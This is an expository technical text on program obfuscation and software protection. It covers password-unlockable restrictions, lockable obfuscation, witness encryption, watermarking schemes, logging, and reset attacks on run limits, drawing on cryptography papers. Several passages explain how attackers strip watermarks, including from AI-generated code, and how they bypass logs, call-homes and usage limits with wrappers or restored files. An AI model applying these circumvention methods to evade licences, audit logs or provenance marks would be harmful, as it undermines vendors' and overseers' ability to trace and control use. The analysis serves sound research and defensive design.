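It's best to check the last condition first, starting with an attacker who can only run the program. If they can work out the blocked answers, the restriction will fail under any obfuscator, and the developer has to block more inputs, change F or keep the program on a server. Obfuscation also fails if running the program isn't enough but the code of every equivalent program reveals the answers, as with the signature program that revealed its own key.

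For some programs, nobody can find a suitable E or prove that none exists. An obfuscated copy of such a program may well resist every attack, but the definition of iO gives the developer no reason to count on it.

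## Restrictions that a password or licence can lift

Many restrictions are meant to be lifted at some point. A trial version becomes the full version when the customer types in a licence key, and a technician's password opens a machine's service menu. The argument with the stripped program fails for these restrictions, because the released program has to compute F on blocked inputs for anyone who has the password or key.

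Give R a second input, w, where the user can enter a password:

R(x, w) = F(x) if x passes the check or w is the password p, and a refusal otherwise.

In the toy case, R(6, p) = 3 and R(7, p) = 6. The table of six permitted answers refuses both inputs, so it is no longer functionally equivalent to R. With a 128-bit password, R and the table differ on only two of 2^131 inputs, and a customer without p has practically no chance of finding either. But iO's guarantee applies only to programs that agree on every input. The restricted-use argument of Garg and colleagues therefore covers a demo version, but not a demo that the customer can upgrade by typing in a key.

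### Storing the output of a generator

The usual fix changes how the program checks the password. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256. The developer picks a random 128-bit password s, computes t = G(s), and stores only t in the program. When a user enters w, the program unlocks if G(w) = t.

Suppose an efficient attack computes F(x*) from O(R) without s. The proof changes the program until the attack has nothing left to find.

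1. *Replace t with a random 256-bit string u.* This step assumes that G is secure. Given a string that is either G(s) or random, anyone can build R around it, obfuscate the result, run the attack and check whether it worked. If it worked noticeably less often with a random string, this procedure would distinguish G's outputs from random strings.
2. *Count the passwords that still work.* The random string u is an output of G with probability at most 2^−128. Otherwise no password works. This step needs no assumption.
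3. *Delete the unlocking branch.* The branch is now dead code, because no w gives G(w) = u. R is therefore functionally equivalent to a stripped program E that refuses every blocked input whatever the user enters as w. After padding, iO lets us replace O(R) with O(E).

If the generator's error and the obfuscator's error are each at most 2^−100, the attack's probability of success is at most 2^−99 + 2^−128 higher on O(R) than on O(E). For the PRF with one blocked input (see "When a blocked feature stays blocked"), the password option raises the bound on the attacker's chance of success from about 2^−98 to about 2^−97.7.

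The order of the steps matters because while t is a real output of G, R and E differ on the input (x*, s), so iO doesn't apply. G's outputs must also be much longer than its inputs. If they were only one bit longer, up to half of all possible strings could be outputs, and some input would often still reach the branch. The version with u exists only in the proof, and the developer never releases it.

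A program can accept several passwords by storing several values of t. In the proof, we then replace these values one at a time, so 1,000 passwords multiply the generator's part of the error by 1,000, from 2^−100 to about 2^−90. The passwords can also unlock different features. To show that a customer with the password for feature A can't access feature B, we replace only B's value of t, and E keeps the code for A.

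The first step requires a random s, which rules out most passwords that people make up. There are about 2 × 10^11 strings of eight lower-case letters, and an attacker who tries a million a second can try them all in 58 hours. No obfuscator can prevent this, since the attacker is only running the program. The program also cannot limit the number of attempts by itself, for reasons given in "Copying, resetting and false inputs".

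### Password checks and digital lockers

A developer who already has E doesn't need iO for any of this. They can release E in readable form together with a copy of F encrypted under s. Customers who pay get s and decrypt F. iO is useful when nobody has written E, or when even paying customers shouldn't see F's source code. (With encryption they get all of it.)

Ordinary encryption also assumes a random key. For weaker passwords, cryptographers started with point functions, which accept only a single secret input p. Ran Canetti gave an obfuscator for them in 1997. It picks a random element r of a suitable group and publishes r and r^p. The resulting program accepts a guess w if r^w = r^p. In a small example with r = 2 and p = 7, working modulo 23, the program contains 2 and 13, since 2^7 = 128 = 13 mod 23. It rejects the guess 5 because 2^5 = 32 = 9 mod 23. For numbers of realistic size, the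 security proof relies on a very strong version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, roughly that r^p looks random even if p is not uniformly random, only hard to guess.

In 2004, Ben Lynn, Manoj Prabhakaran and Amit Sahai used a random oracle instead. Their program stores the oracle's value at p and compares it with the oracle's value at w. They also combined such checks into obfuscated access-control systems. Wee's 2005 construction did not use a random oracle.

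These programs only answer yes or no. In *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*, Canetti and Dakdouk (2008) study programs they call digital lockers, which output a long secret string when the user enters p. That string could be F's code. Learning anything about the contents should be as hard as trying every possible password. If people choose from a list of a million passwords, an attacker can find the right one in at most a million attempts but has no faster method.

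A developer can build a locker for a 128-bit key from password checks alone, then use the key to encrypt contents of any length. The developer publishes 129 checks. The first accepts p, so the user can test whether a password is right. Each of the others represents one bit of the key, and accepts p if the bit is 1 or a random string if it is 0. This requires checks that stay secure when many of them share a password, and some kinds do not. If each check stores only the oracle's value at p, all the checks for p look identical and anyone can read off the key. Canetti's checks avoid this particular problem because each uses a fresh r.

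### Programs that compute something and then compare

A licence check usually does more than compare a typed password with a stored one. It may decrypt a file or pick out certain characters first. Two papers from 2017 independently showed how to obfuscate such programs under the learning with errors (LWE) assumption: Goyal, Koppula and Waters, in *Lockable Obfuscation*, and Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*. The program contains a function f, a target y and a message m:

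L(w) = m if f(w) = y, and a refusal otherwise.

Here f can be any efficiently computable function whose output is long enough. Goyal and colleagues call y the lock value and choose it at random. They require a simulator that receives only the sizes of f and m, and whose output no efficient test can distinguish from the obfuscated program. Unlike the simulator for black-box obfuscation, this one doesn't need to run the program, because the program would almost certainly reject every input it tried.

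Wichs and Zirdelis allow targets that aren't completely random, as long as y has enough pseudo-entropy given f and m. No efficient test may be able to distinguish y from a string drawn from a large number of possibilities, even given f and m. The condition fails if f outputs only "valid" or "invalid", because the attacker can guess the target. It also fails if f's code contains y, however long y is.

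The same condition must hold given everything else the attacker has, which is why the theorem does not contradict the 2001 impossibility proof. The program D in that proof has the form above, with f(P) = P(a) and y = b, where a and b are the two secret strings. D is safe to release on its own, but an attacker who also has C, which maps a to b, has enough information to determine b from f, so the guarantee no longer applies.

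Wichs and Zirdelis explain that a program can be useful even when the inputs it accepts are hard to find, because some users know more about y than others. The program works for those who know enough and is secure against those who don't.

One of their examples comes close to a licence check. The program contains a decryption key and a target y, and tests whether a given encrypted message decrypts to y. A vendor could issue each licence as a fresh encryption of y, so that no two look alike. Someone without a licence learns nothing about the key. But a licence and the key together determine y, so y has no entropy left, and the theorem doesn't rule out that a customer could extract the key and produce licences for others.

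The construction begins by writing f as a branching program, a flowchart that moves through a few states in many levels. Each level reads one input bit, which decides how its states lead to those of the next. The obfuscator gives every state a matrix A. For each level and each value of the input bit, it picks a small secret matrix S and uses a trapdoor to compute a small matrix C such that

A·C ≈ S·A′

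for all the states of that level at once. A′ is the matrix of the state that comes next, and ≈ allows for small errors. The user gets the matrices C and those of the starting states. Multiplying a starting matrix by the right C at each level produces roughly the product of all the secrets times the matrix of the final state. That result looks random, and on its own it doesn't reveal which final state the program reached.

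Each output bit of f has its own branching program, and all the programs use the same secrets. The obfuscator chooses the final matrices so that the ones for the bits of y add up to zero. If f(w) = y, the terms containing the secrets cancel when the user adds up the results, and only the small errors remain.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with numbers modulo 101 in place of the matrices and an f that has two output bits. The final number for the first bit is 17 if the bit is 0 and 58 if it is 1. For the second bit, it is 43 if the bit is 0 and 22 if it is 1. The value y is the bit string 10, and the secrets multiply to 3.

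| f(w) | Sum of the final numbers | Times 3, mod 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 17 + 43 = 60 | 79 |
| 01 | 17 + 22 = 39 | 16 |
| 10 | 58 + 43 = 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 58 + 22 = 80 | 38 |

With errors of at most 2, a result between −2 and 2 means that f(w) = y, and the program reveals m.

The security proof first shows that if y has enough entropy, the final matrices look like unrelated random ones, even though one selection of them adds up to zero. LWE then makes S·A′ plus errors look random on the last level, and the proof repeats this argument for each earlier level until nothing in the program depends on f. Further steps extend the method from branching programs to general circuits. Goyal and colleagues point out that, unlike many iO proofs, this one does not go through the possible inputs one by one, so it needs only the ordinary assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves LWE.

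A lockable program releases a fixed message, so the developer still has to write E for customers who haven't paid. Those who know a few dozen lines of cryptographic code will find this much less demanding than general iO, which requires stronger assumptions.

### Release on proof of a condition

Sometimes the developer wants to unlock F for anyone who can show that something is true. Suppose a vendor promises the full version to whoever finds an input that its sorting routine sorts wrongly. With witness encryption, the vendor can encrypt s so that any such input decrypts it, and nobody has to judge the claims. If the routine has no bug, no such input exists and s stays hidden.

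To build witness encryption, Garg and colleagues need iO only for shallow circuits, because a shallow circuit can check a solution. Such iO is easier to construct than iO for all programs.

Witness encryption and lockable obfuscation can together hide a whole program P that never outputs 1. The developer picks a random lock value y and encrypts it under the puzzle "find an input on which P outputs 1". They then release a lockable program that tries to decrypt y with the user's input and outputs 1 if it succeeds. If the puzzle has no solution, y stays hidden, so the lockable program hides everything inside it, including P. Wichs and Zirdelis call this null iO, and whether it implies full iO was an open problem when they wrote.

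The definition of witness encryption gives no security guarantee if the sorting routine has a bug, even one that nobody has found. The generator trick avoids this problem for passwords, because nobody can distinguish the solvable puzzle "Find w such that G(w) = t" from one that has no solution. The bug puzzle has no such indistinguishable, unsolvable counterpart, and neither do the puzzles for most licences.

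### Signed licences

Vendors often sign their licences. A licence might be the text "customer 4711, all features, until 2028" with a digital signature, and the program contains only the public key that checks it. The vendor can then issue new licences without changing the program. But every text has a valid signature, even if the vendor never issues it, so the unlocking branch is never dead code. With an ordinary signature scheme, swapping in a different public key doesn't make it dead code either, because valid signatures exist for that key too.

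Differing-inputs obfuscation, the stronger notion from the 2001 paper, would solve the problem. It covers any efficient procedure that outputs two programs of the same size, P and Q, and some extra information z. If no efficient algorithm can use P, Q and z to find an input on which P and Q differ, then no efficient algorithm given z must be able to tell O(P) from O(Q). Here P is R, the program with the signature check, and Q is E padded to the same size. They differ only on inputs with a valid licence, and finding one means forging a signature. O(R) would therefore protect F against anyone without a licence as well as O(E) does.

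Boyle, Chung and Pass study a close variant in *On Extractability Obfuscation*. They show that extractability obfuscation is equivalent to a kind of witness encryption in which what the user gets depends on the solution. In their example, someone encrypts the names in a social network so that anyone who knows a group of 100 people who are all connected to each other can read only those 100 names. A vendor could use this for licences that each unlock a different set of features.

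They also prove that iO already gives this protection if the two programs differ on only polynomially many inputs. If P and Q differ on a single unknown input, an attacker who can tell O(P) from O(Q) can be used to find that input. Let M be a program that behaves like P on the first half of the inputs and like Q on the second half. M is equivalent to P if the differing input is in the first half, and to Q if it is in the second. By iO, the attacker can't tell O(M) from the obfuscation of the equivalent program, but can still tell it from the obfuscation of the other. Testing the attacker on both pairs shows which half contains the differing input. Repeating the test on the remaining half each time finds a 128-bit input in 128 rounds.

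With more differing inputs, the attacker's advantage can split between the two halves, but the differing inputs split too. If the advantage is 1/2 and there are 1,000 differing inputs, some sequence of halvings leads to a single input that still accounts for an advantage of about 1/2,000, which repeated tests can detect. With 2^128 differing inputs, each might account for only 2^−129, which is too small to detect, so the search fails.

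The toy program with a 128-bit password differs from E on two inputs, so iO protects it even if the developer writes the check as a plain comparison with p. The theorem doesn't cover signed licences, because there are far too many valid ones.

### Evidence against the general notion

Garg, Gentry and colleagues argue in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption* that no obfuscator can achieve differing-inputs obfuscation for all programs and all extra information. They use two programs, P and Q, that check the signature on a message, much as a program might check a licence. Both output 0 if the signature is invalid. If it is valid, P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1.

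The extra information z is an obfuscated program that contains the signing key. It takes any program as input, hashes that program's code, signs the hash, runs the program on the signed hash, and returns the one-bit result. An attacker who enters O(P) gets 0, and one who enters O(Q) gets 1, so the attacker can always tell them apart. z never outputs a signature, so each query reveals at most one bit about the signature on a new message, and the paper proves that someone who can only query z can't forge one.

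If some obfuscator can hide the signatures inside z, general differing-inputs obfuscation doesn't exist. Nobody knows whether such an obfuscator exists, but the paper reports no known attack on the existing candidates. Such an obfuscator would also rule out extractable witness encryption, in which anyone who can decrypt must be able to find a solution.

Bellare, Stepanovs and Waters (2016), in *New Negative Results on Differing-Inputs Obfuscation*, replaced this special assumption with more familiar ones for programs that accept inputs of any length. If one-way functions exist that resist even attacks running for a certain superpolynomial time (sub-exponential security), then differing-inputs obfuscation with the same level of security does not exist. If iO for circuits with that security also exists, even differing-inputs obfuscation with ordinary polynomial security is impossible. Their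 proof obfuscates z with iO and rules out forgeries one message at a time, so the error at each step must be very small. The proof doesn't apply if the programs have a fixed limit on input length or if z is short.

Forbidding extra information altogether doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because a program can print that information itself when given a special input. In *Limits of Extractability Assumptions with Distributional Auxiliary Input*, Boyle and Pass obtain negative results in that setting too.

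None of these results breaks a real licence check. No vendor would publish a tool that signs the hash of any program and then runs that program on the signature. Garg, Gentry and colleagues themselves consider it reasonable to assume security for specific programs with specific extra information. But a vendor who does so relies on an assumption about a single product, and few people are likely to have studied that assumption.

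A vendor who can limit the number of licences can do better by generating a million random passwords in advance and storing the million values of t in the program, which takes 32 megabytes. Licence number i is the i-th password, and the vendor hands them out over the years. The generator trick works for all of them, with a total error of about 2^−80 if each replacement adds 2^−100. The vendor has to decide before release what each licence number unlocks, whereas a signed licence can contain any terms.

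### Leaked passwords

These guarantees apply only to attackers who don't have a password. Once a customer posts a password online, it unlocks every copy that accepts it, and the vendor can't change the values of t in copies already sold. In the scheme with a million licences, every copy accepts every licence, so a single leaked licence unlocks every copy.

The vendor can limit the damage by building each copy with its own t, so that a leaked password opens only one copy. The customer can still post that copy along with the password. The section "Marks and reports that an attacker can strip from a program" covers how the vendor might then find out whose copy it was.

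## Marks and reports that an attacker can strip from a program

A vendor can put a different mark, such as a customer number, in each copy of a program before selling it. If a copy turns up on a file-sharing site, the mark shows which customer posted it. Barak and colleagues mention protecting such marks from being found and deleted as an intuitive use of obfuscation, but the same paper shows that customers could themselves use iO to erase any mark that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

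### What a watermark has to do

A software watermarking scheme has two algorithms that use a secret key K. Mark takes a program and a message and produces a marked program. Extract takes any program and returns the message in it, or reports that there is none. Barak and colleagues set these conditions:

- The marked program gives the same output as the original on every input and is at most polynomially larger.
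- Extract recovers the message from a marked program.
- For any program chosen without knowledge of K, Extract finds a message only with negligible probability.
- An efficient attacker can't remove the mark while keeping the program's behaviour.

The last condition is hard to make precise. If a function can be learned from queries, an attacker can write an unmarked program for it. Barak and colleagues therefore first required only that removing a mark be no easier than writing an equivalent program with query access alone. This requirement can't be met for the programs they built whose source code can be recovered from any working copy. An attacker can recover the original, unmarked source from the marked version, while someone with only query access can't write any equivalent program.

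They then weakened the condition about as far as possible, requiring only that every attacker fail noticeably often on at least one program and message. A scheme could satisfy this even if attackers stripped the mark from every program 99% of the time.

### Obfuscation as a mark remover

In the toy case, the vendor could write the customer number in three idle gates, using an OR gate for 1 and an AND gate for 0. Customer 5 (101 in binary) gets OR, AND, OR, and customer 6 (110) gets OR, OR, AND. The two copies have the same size and behaviour. If customer 5 runs their copy through an indistinguishability obfuscator before posting it, nobody can tell whether it came from customer 5 or customer 6.

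The general proof covers every way of hiding a mark. Let M be the marked version of a program P, and let P′ be P padded to the size of M.

1. The obfuscated program O(P′) has nothing to do with K, so Extract almost never finds a message in it.
2. M and P′ are functionally equivalent and the same size, so no efficient test tells O(M) from O(P′).
3. Extract is itself an efficient test, so it almost never finds a message in O(M) either.

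If Extract's false-alarm probability and the obfuscator's error are each at most 2^−100, Extract finds the mark in O(M) with probability at most 2^−99. So even the weakest form of watermarking can't exist alongside efficient iO.

The attacker only has to run the obfuscator O on the marked copy. They don't need to know K, where the mark is or what P looked like, because P′ appears only in the proof. Obfuscating the program first doesn't help the vendor, since the attacker can obfuscate it again. The attack makes the program larger and slower, which is a serious obstacle with today's obfuscators.

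### Marks that change a few outputs

Barak and colleagues noticed that their proof fails if the marked program is allowed to differ slightly from the original. The vendor could then mark a program by changing its output on one random input and using an obfuscator to hide the change.

Suppose a vendor wants to mark a program that computes a pseudorandom function F. The vendor picks a random input x* and a random 128-bit string y*, and writes a program M that outputs y* on x* and F(x) on every other input x. The vendor sells O(M), the obfuscated version of M, and keeps x* and y* secret. An honest customer will practically never enter x*. To test a suspect program, the vendor runs it on x* and checks whether the answer is y*. Obfuscating the program again doesn't remove this mark, because obfuscation preserves the answer on x*.

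An attacker who could find x* would simply correct the answer there. The proof that they can't find it changes the program in three steps:

1. Replace the key in M with a key punctured at x*. M never uses the key on x*, so its behaviour stays the same, and iO hides the change (after padding).
2. Replace y* with the true value F(x*). Both look random to anyone who has only the punctured key.
3. Put the full key back and delete the special case. The behaviour again stays the same, so iO hides this change too.

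The result is an obfuscated copy of the unmarked program, which contains no information about x*, so x* is a random input to the attacker. If the attacker's program is right on 1% of inputs, it gives the expected answer on x* about 1% of the time. If the vendor hides 1,000 such points, the probability that the program gives the expected answer on none of them is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

### Detection by anyone

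This simple scheme works only while the vendor keeps x* secret. If the vendor published x* so that a court or a shop could check for marks on its own, attackers would add a line that changes the program's output on x*. Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2015) solved this problem for PRFs in *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*. In their scheme, anyone can detect the mark with a public key, and the mark survives any attack that leaves the program correct on even a small fraction of inputs. The marked program gives wrong outputs on a negligible share of inputs.

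The construction needs special inputs that anyone can produce but attackers can't recognise. Roughly, it uses a public encryption key whose ciphertexts look like random inputs, and it hides the matching decryption key inside every marked program. The detector runs the suspect program on a random input b, encrypts b together with the output, and runs the program again on the ciphertext. A marked program tries to decrypt every input. If the result is one of its own input-output pairs, it returns a special answer that the detector can check. Otherwise it outputs F's value as usual.

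The pair matters because the security definition lets attackers have their own programs marked. If all marked programs reacted to the same inputs, an attacker could compare the marked and unmarked versions of their own program on each query and block any query on which the two differed. With the pairs, the attacker's program and the stolen one react to different inputs, so this filter doesn't work.

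An earlier version, *Publicly Verifiable Software Watermarking* (Cohen, Holmgren and Vaikuntanathan, 2015), assumes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions that never give two inputs the same output. The scheme therefore relies on iO to protect marks that slightly change a program's behavior, even though iO can erase marks that leave the behavior exactly the same.

### Colluding customers and trusted authorities

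If the vendor gives each copy its own hidden points, three customers can defeat the simple scheme by writing a program that runs all three copies and outputs the majority answer. Each copy is wrong only on its own hidden points, where the other two give the correct answer. The scheme with public detection wasn't designed to resist collusion either. Schemes that resist it followed in 2019 and 2020.

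Most schemes also require customers to trust whoever holds the marking key, because that person can remove anyone's mark. In *Public-Key Watermarking Schemes for Pseudorandom Functions*, Yang, Yu and colleagues built the first schemes in which both marking and detection are public, so nobody has this power. They used a PRF in which each function has its own detection key, or "hint". The Extract algorithm can recover the hint from the code of any program that computes the function, even approximately, but someone who can only query the program can't. The schemes use the kind of program that made black-box obfuscation impossible.

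Their constructions differ in their assumptions and in how much damage the mark survives:

| Assumptions | What the program carries | Share of outputs the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice problems | A mark, but no message | Negligible |
| Lattice problems | A message | Exponentially small |
| Lattice problems, circular security of an FHE scheme | A mark, but no message | Just under 1/6 |
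| Lattice problems, iO | A message | Negligible |
| All of these | A message | Just under 1/6 |

Circular security means that the encryption stays secure when it encrypts its own key. Embedding a customer number requires a scheme that can carry a message. Of these, only the one with the exponentially small share resists collusion. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Public-Key Watermarkable PRFs with Dynamic Bounded Collusion*, extended this approach so that the designer no longer has to fix the maximum number of colluding customers at setup.

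A vendor who wants to accuse a customer also has to rule out that someone else forged the mark. *From Weak to Strong Watermarking*, by Hopper, Molnar and Wagner, compares a real scheme with an ideal one that keeps a list of everything it has marked and finds a mark only in objects similar to those on the list. An attacker wins by removing a mark or by making one appear where it doesn't belong, for instance by copying it from another object. If anyone can mark programs, a forger can put another customer's number in one. Yang and colleagues leave open how to combine their public schemes with protection against such forgeries by people who lack the marking key.

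### What nobody can mark

Marking remains impossible for functions that people can learn from queries, such as the one in the toy case. Being hard to learn doesn't guarantee that a function can be marked, since Cohen, Holmgren and Vaikuntanathan also found PRFs that nobody can watermark, even in a very weak sense.

*Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (Liu and Zhandry, 2024) reports that provably secure marks seem limited to programs that perform cryptographic operations. It shows that a mark on one component can carry over to a larger scheme. For example, a message m can be encrypted by picking a random r and sending r along with F(r) combined with m, where F is a pseudorandom function (PRF). A pirated decryption program has to compute F on random inputs, and a marked PRF is designed so that any program able to do this still carries the mark. The method works for many kinds of encryption,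 but security proofs for signature schemes often don't meet its conditions.

A vendor could use this to mark the key that decrypts a photo filter, but not the filter itself. A customer who has decrypted the filter can post it without the key, and the posted copy carries no mark.

The usual definition of watermarking also has a gap, which Goyal, Kim and colleagues call a major flaw in *Beyond Software Watermarking*. The definition protects a mark only in programs that still compute the function's outputs. It doesn't cover a program that gives only the first quarter of each output, even though such a program could decrypt a quarter of every message. Their traceable PRFs keep the mark in any program that can still tell the function's outputs from random strings.

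### Marks in ordinary code

Commercial watermarks don't come with such proofs. *MATRIX* (2026) describes existing methods that reorder a program's functions, add Java methods that carry the mark, or make the running program reveal the mark in a particular state. Reordering functions and adding unused methods don't change what the program outputs, so iO would erase these marks, though much simpler tools can be enough.

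The clearest recent evidence concerns code written by AI language models, which produce words and symbols, called tokens, one at a time. Many watermarks for such code use a secret rule that favours some choices for the next token based on the previous few. A detector then counts how often the favoured choices appear. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disappearing Ink*, tested three of these watermarks with two models, two programming languages and four ordinary obfuscators. They measured detection by the probability that a marked program scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. For each language, at least one obfuscator pushed all of these probabilities below 0.6.

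They also give a theoretical explanation. Suppose an attacker keeps applying random edits that preserve behaviour and that later edits can undo, such as renaming a variable or adding a comment. They prove that after enough edits, the result depends only on which programs the edits can reach, not on which of those programs the attacker started with. They then assume that the detector finds marks equally often in each such group of programs, which held in 96.11% of the 1,620 groups they tested. Under this assumption, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate misses about 99% of marked programs after these edits.

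The argument resembles the proof that iO erases marks, because in both the attacker replaces the marked program with one that depends only, or almost only, on what the program does. Zhang and colleagues need an assumption about the detector, but their attack runs on a normal computer with free tools.

Newer schemes do better without solving the problem. *CLASP* (2025) stores the mark in choices between equivalent ways of writing the same code. It recovered more of the mark than its competitors after every attack tested, but the accuracy of all the methods fell as the attacks got stronger. The attackers in these tests also didn't know the exact marking strategy, whereas the cryptographic definitions assume that they know everything except the key. (Marks that owners put in the weights of AI models are a separate matter, covered in "Restrictions built into AI models".)

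### Logs and calls home

Some programs have to record how people use them. Suppose a police force may search a database only if the search program logs every query for an inspector to review. On query x, the program outputs the search result F(x) and a log entry. An officer can avoid the log by writing a wrapper, a second program that runs the first, passes on F(x) and discards the log entry.

The wrapper works against every obfuscator, including a perfect black box, because it only runs the program. Signing or encrypting the log entries prevents the officer from altering them but not from deleting them. If the program writes the log to disk, the officer can run the program on a simulated computer and then discard the simulated disk.

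A call home has the same weakness if the program sends a message and carries on, because the user can block the connection. If the program waits for a reply of "OK", the wrapper can send one. The vendor can sign the replies, but the user may be able to record a genuine reply and play it back, as "Copying, resetting and false inputs" explains.

A log becomes hard to avoid when the user needs something from the server to get the result. The simplest solution is to keep part of F on the server. If all of F has to be in the program, the vendor can in effect give each input its own password. The server has a PRF f with key k, and on receiving x it logs x and returns the token f(x). With G the generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, the released program is an obfuscated version of

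R(x, w) = F(x) if G(w) = G(f(x)), and a refusal otherwise.

Suppose a user never asks for the token for x*. If we puncture k at x*, f(x*) looks like a random password, and the generator argument from "Restrictions that a password or licence can lift" applies. So if F is also a PRF, F(x*) looks random to the user, who can't get it without leaving an entry in the server's log.

This log counts different inputs, not uses, because a user who has the token for x can run the program on x repeatedly or give the token to someone else. The log entry also doesn't show what the user did with F(x).

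### Withholding output or accompanying it

Some mechanisms withhold F(x) from the user until a condition holds. Others give the user F(x) and add something, such as a log entry, a warning or a message to the vendor. Obfuscation can protect mechanisms that withhold F(x), under the conditions in the earlier sections. It can't force anyone to keep an addition, because the program already gives the user F(x) and a short wrapper can discard the rest.

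Sometimes a mark is harder to separate from the program's output. Suppose a trial photo editor stamps a logo on every exported picture. If the logo is opaque, the exported picture doesn't contain the pixels underneath, so the user has to guess them. If the logo is translucent and adds 30 to the brightness of each pixel it covers, a user who knows the pattern can subtract 30, turning a pixel of 150 back to 120. This recovers every pixel except those so bright that adding 30 exceeded the maximum. Obfuscating the editor makes no difference in either case, because the user works on the exported picture.

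The PRF watermark survives because the user can't separate it from the useful output. The detector's queries look like ordinary inputs, so a program that ignored them would have to ignore ordinary inputs too. But the mark doesn't stop anyone from using the program, and the vendor can learn nothing from it without access to a pirated copy. Yang and colleagues' detector needs the copy's code, while Liu and Zhandry's method only needs to run the copy, which means that method could also work on one that a pirate offers as an online service.

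### Reports of deletion

A vendor who rents out software may want proof that the customer has deleted it when the rental ends. No program can provide this on ordinary computers, because the customer can copy the program, delete one copy and truthfully report that deletion.

Storing a key as a quantum state can let a customer prove that they have deleted it, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such keys for encryption, PRFs and signatures. The vendor needs only an ordinary computer and connection, and the security proofs assume that LWE is hard.

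The basic scheme has a row of positions, each with two ordinary keys, either of which works. At some positions the customer holds one of the two keys, and at others a quantum combination of both, without knowing which positions are which. To delete the key, the customer measures every position in a particular way and sends the results to the vendor, who checks them at the positions that held combinations. Producing correct results there destroys the information about which key the customer held at the other positions.

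Watermarks then help to show that the customer can no longer use the key. The two keys at each position carry different marks. If the customer still had a working program after deletion, extracting its marks would reveal which keys it used, and that information should no longer exist. To rent software this way, customers need quantum computers that can store the key for the whole rental period.

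## Copying, resetting and false inputs

An obfuscated program is still a file that its user can copy, restart and run on any input. It therefore can't count how often people use it or stop working on a certain date, and the vendor can't recall it. These limits apply even to a perfect black box, because the user only has to run the program to get around such restrictions.

### A limit of ten runs

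Suppose a trial version should run ten times. The program keeps its count in a file s, so it really has two inputs:

The program R takes an input x and a file s that records the number of runs so far. If s shows fewer than ten runs, R returns F(x) and a new file with the count raised by one. Otherwise, it returns a refusal.

Encrypting and signing the file stops users from reading or forging a count, but not from restoring an old copy. A user can copy the file before the first run, when it shows zero runs, and put the copy back after ten runs to get ten more. Hiding the count elsewhere on the disk doesn't help, because the user can run the program on a simulated computer and restore the whole machine to an earlier state. Cryptographers call this a reset attack (Matthew Green, *One-Time Programs*, blog post, 2022).

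The argument with the stripped program E gives no protection here, because R computes F(x) for every x when given the original file. No input is really blocked, and any program equivalent to R must be able to compute all of F.

Limits on password attempts fail in the same way. If a document is locked with a four-digit PIN and the program allows ten guesses, a thief should have a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening it. But the thief can try all 10,000 PINs by restoring the file 999 times.

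### Dates, places and people

The date is also an input. If a program is meant to expire at the end of 2027, a user in 2030 can set the computer's clock back. Users can also give false coordinates to a program meant to run in only one country, or a recorded image to one that checks its owner's face.

Signed inputs solve part of the problem. Suppose the vendor's server publishes a signed statement of the date every morning, and R requires one. The statement for 1 March proves that 1 March has arrived, provided the server never signs in advance. But the user could save that statement and reuse it later, so it can't prove that 2 March hasn't arrived. Signed dates can therefore keep a feature blocked until a certain day, but they can't make it expire.

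The standard defence against replayed messages is for the program to send the server a random number, called a challenge. The server signs that number together with the date, and the program rejects any other reply. But an obfuscated program has to take its randomness from the user's computer or calculate it from its inputs, so the user can make it pick the same number again and replay the old reply.

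The server has more control if its reply depends on the input x, as in the logging scheme where each input needs its own token. It can count the tokens, check who is asking, and stop issuing them when a subscription ends. The user can then still run the program on inputs they already have tokens for, but not on new ones. But the user depends on the server staying online, and in the simple version the server sees every input.

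### One-time programs

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) proposed using very simple hardware, with no server, to limit how many times a program can be run. A one-time program lets the user compute a function F on one input of their choice and reveals nothing else about F. Formally, for every efficient attacker who has the program, there must be an efficient simulator that can query F only once and is also given F's running time and memory use on that input. No efficient test, even one given F, may distinguish the simulator's output from the attacker's.

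The hardware is called a one-time memory. It holds two keys, and the user asks for one of them. The device sets a bit to show that it has been used, hands over the key and refuses all further requests. The security proof needs only two assumptions about the device: nobody can reset that bit, and memory that the device never reads doesn't leak.

The software is a garbled circuit, a technique due to Andrew Yao. The vendor picks two random keys for every wire in the circuit for F, one standing for 0 and one for 1. Each gate becomes a table of encrypted keys. For an AND gate, the entry for inputs 1 and 0 contains the output wire's 0-key, encrypted under the first wire's 1-key and the second wire's 0-key. Someone with one key per input wire can open exactly one entry in each table. They work through the circuit this way and translate the final keys into F's output, without learning which bits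 the intermediate keys stand for.

Each input bit needs its own one-time memory, which holds both keys for that wire. In the toy case, F has three input bits. To compute F(6), the user reads the keys for 1, 1 and 0 from the three memories and can never get the other three. To limit the user to ten runs, the vendor can garble the circuit ten times with fresh keys and supply 30 memories.

This simple version has a gap in its proof. The usual simulator for garbled circuits needs the output before it makes a fake circuit, but here the attacker can study the circuit and open some of the memories before settling on an input. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore put a random bit in each memory, which the memory releases whichever key the user requests, and mask the real output with all of these bits together. The simulator can then query F(x) after the attacker opens the last memory, and set the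 last bit so that the fake circuit gives the right answer.

The hardware does very little work, however complicated F is. But the garbled circuit is at least about as large as F's longest running time, and each run uses up one garbled circuit.

### Phones and secure processors

As far as Green knew in 2022, nobody had built one-time memories for real use. He and his colleagues proposed making them from "lockboxes", which phones and cloud backup services already use to store a key under a password and erase it after too many wrong guesses.

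Suppose a vendor puts two keys in separate lockboxes that each allow one guess. The first key's box has password 0, the second's has password 1, and the vendor shuffles the boxes. An honest user who wants the first key enters 0 in both, which opens one box and erases the other. A cheating user enters 0 in one box and, if it opens, enters 1 in the other, which gets both keys half the time.

To prevent this, the vendor splits each key into 40 pieces, all of which are needed, and spreads them over 80 shuffled boxes. A cheat now has to guess the password of every box, and with about 10^23 possible arrangements, this almost never works. Further techniques reduce the total to several thousand boxes for a program with inputs of any length.

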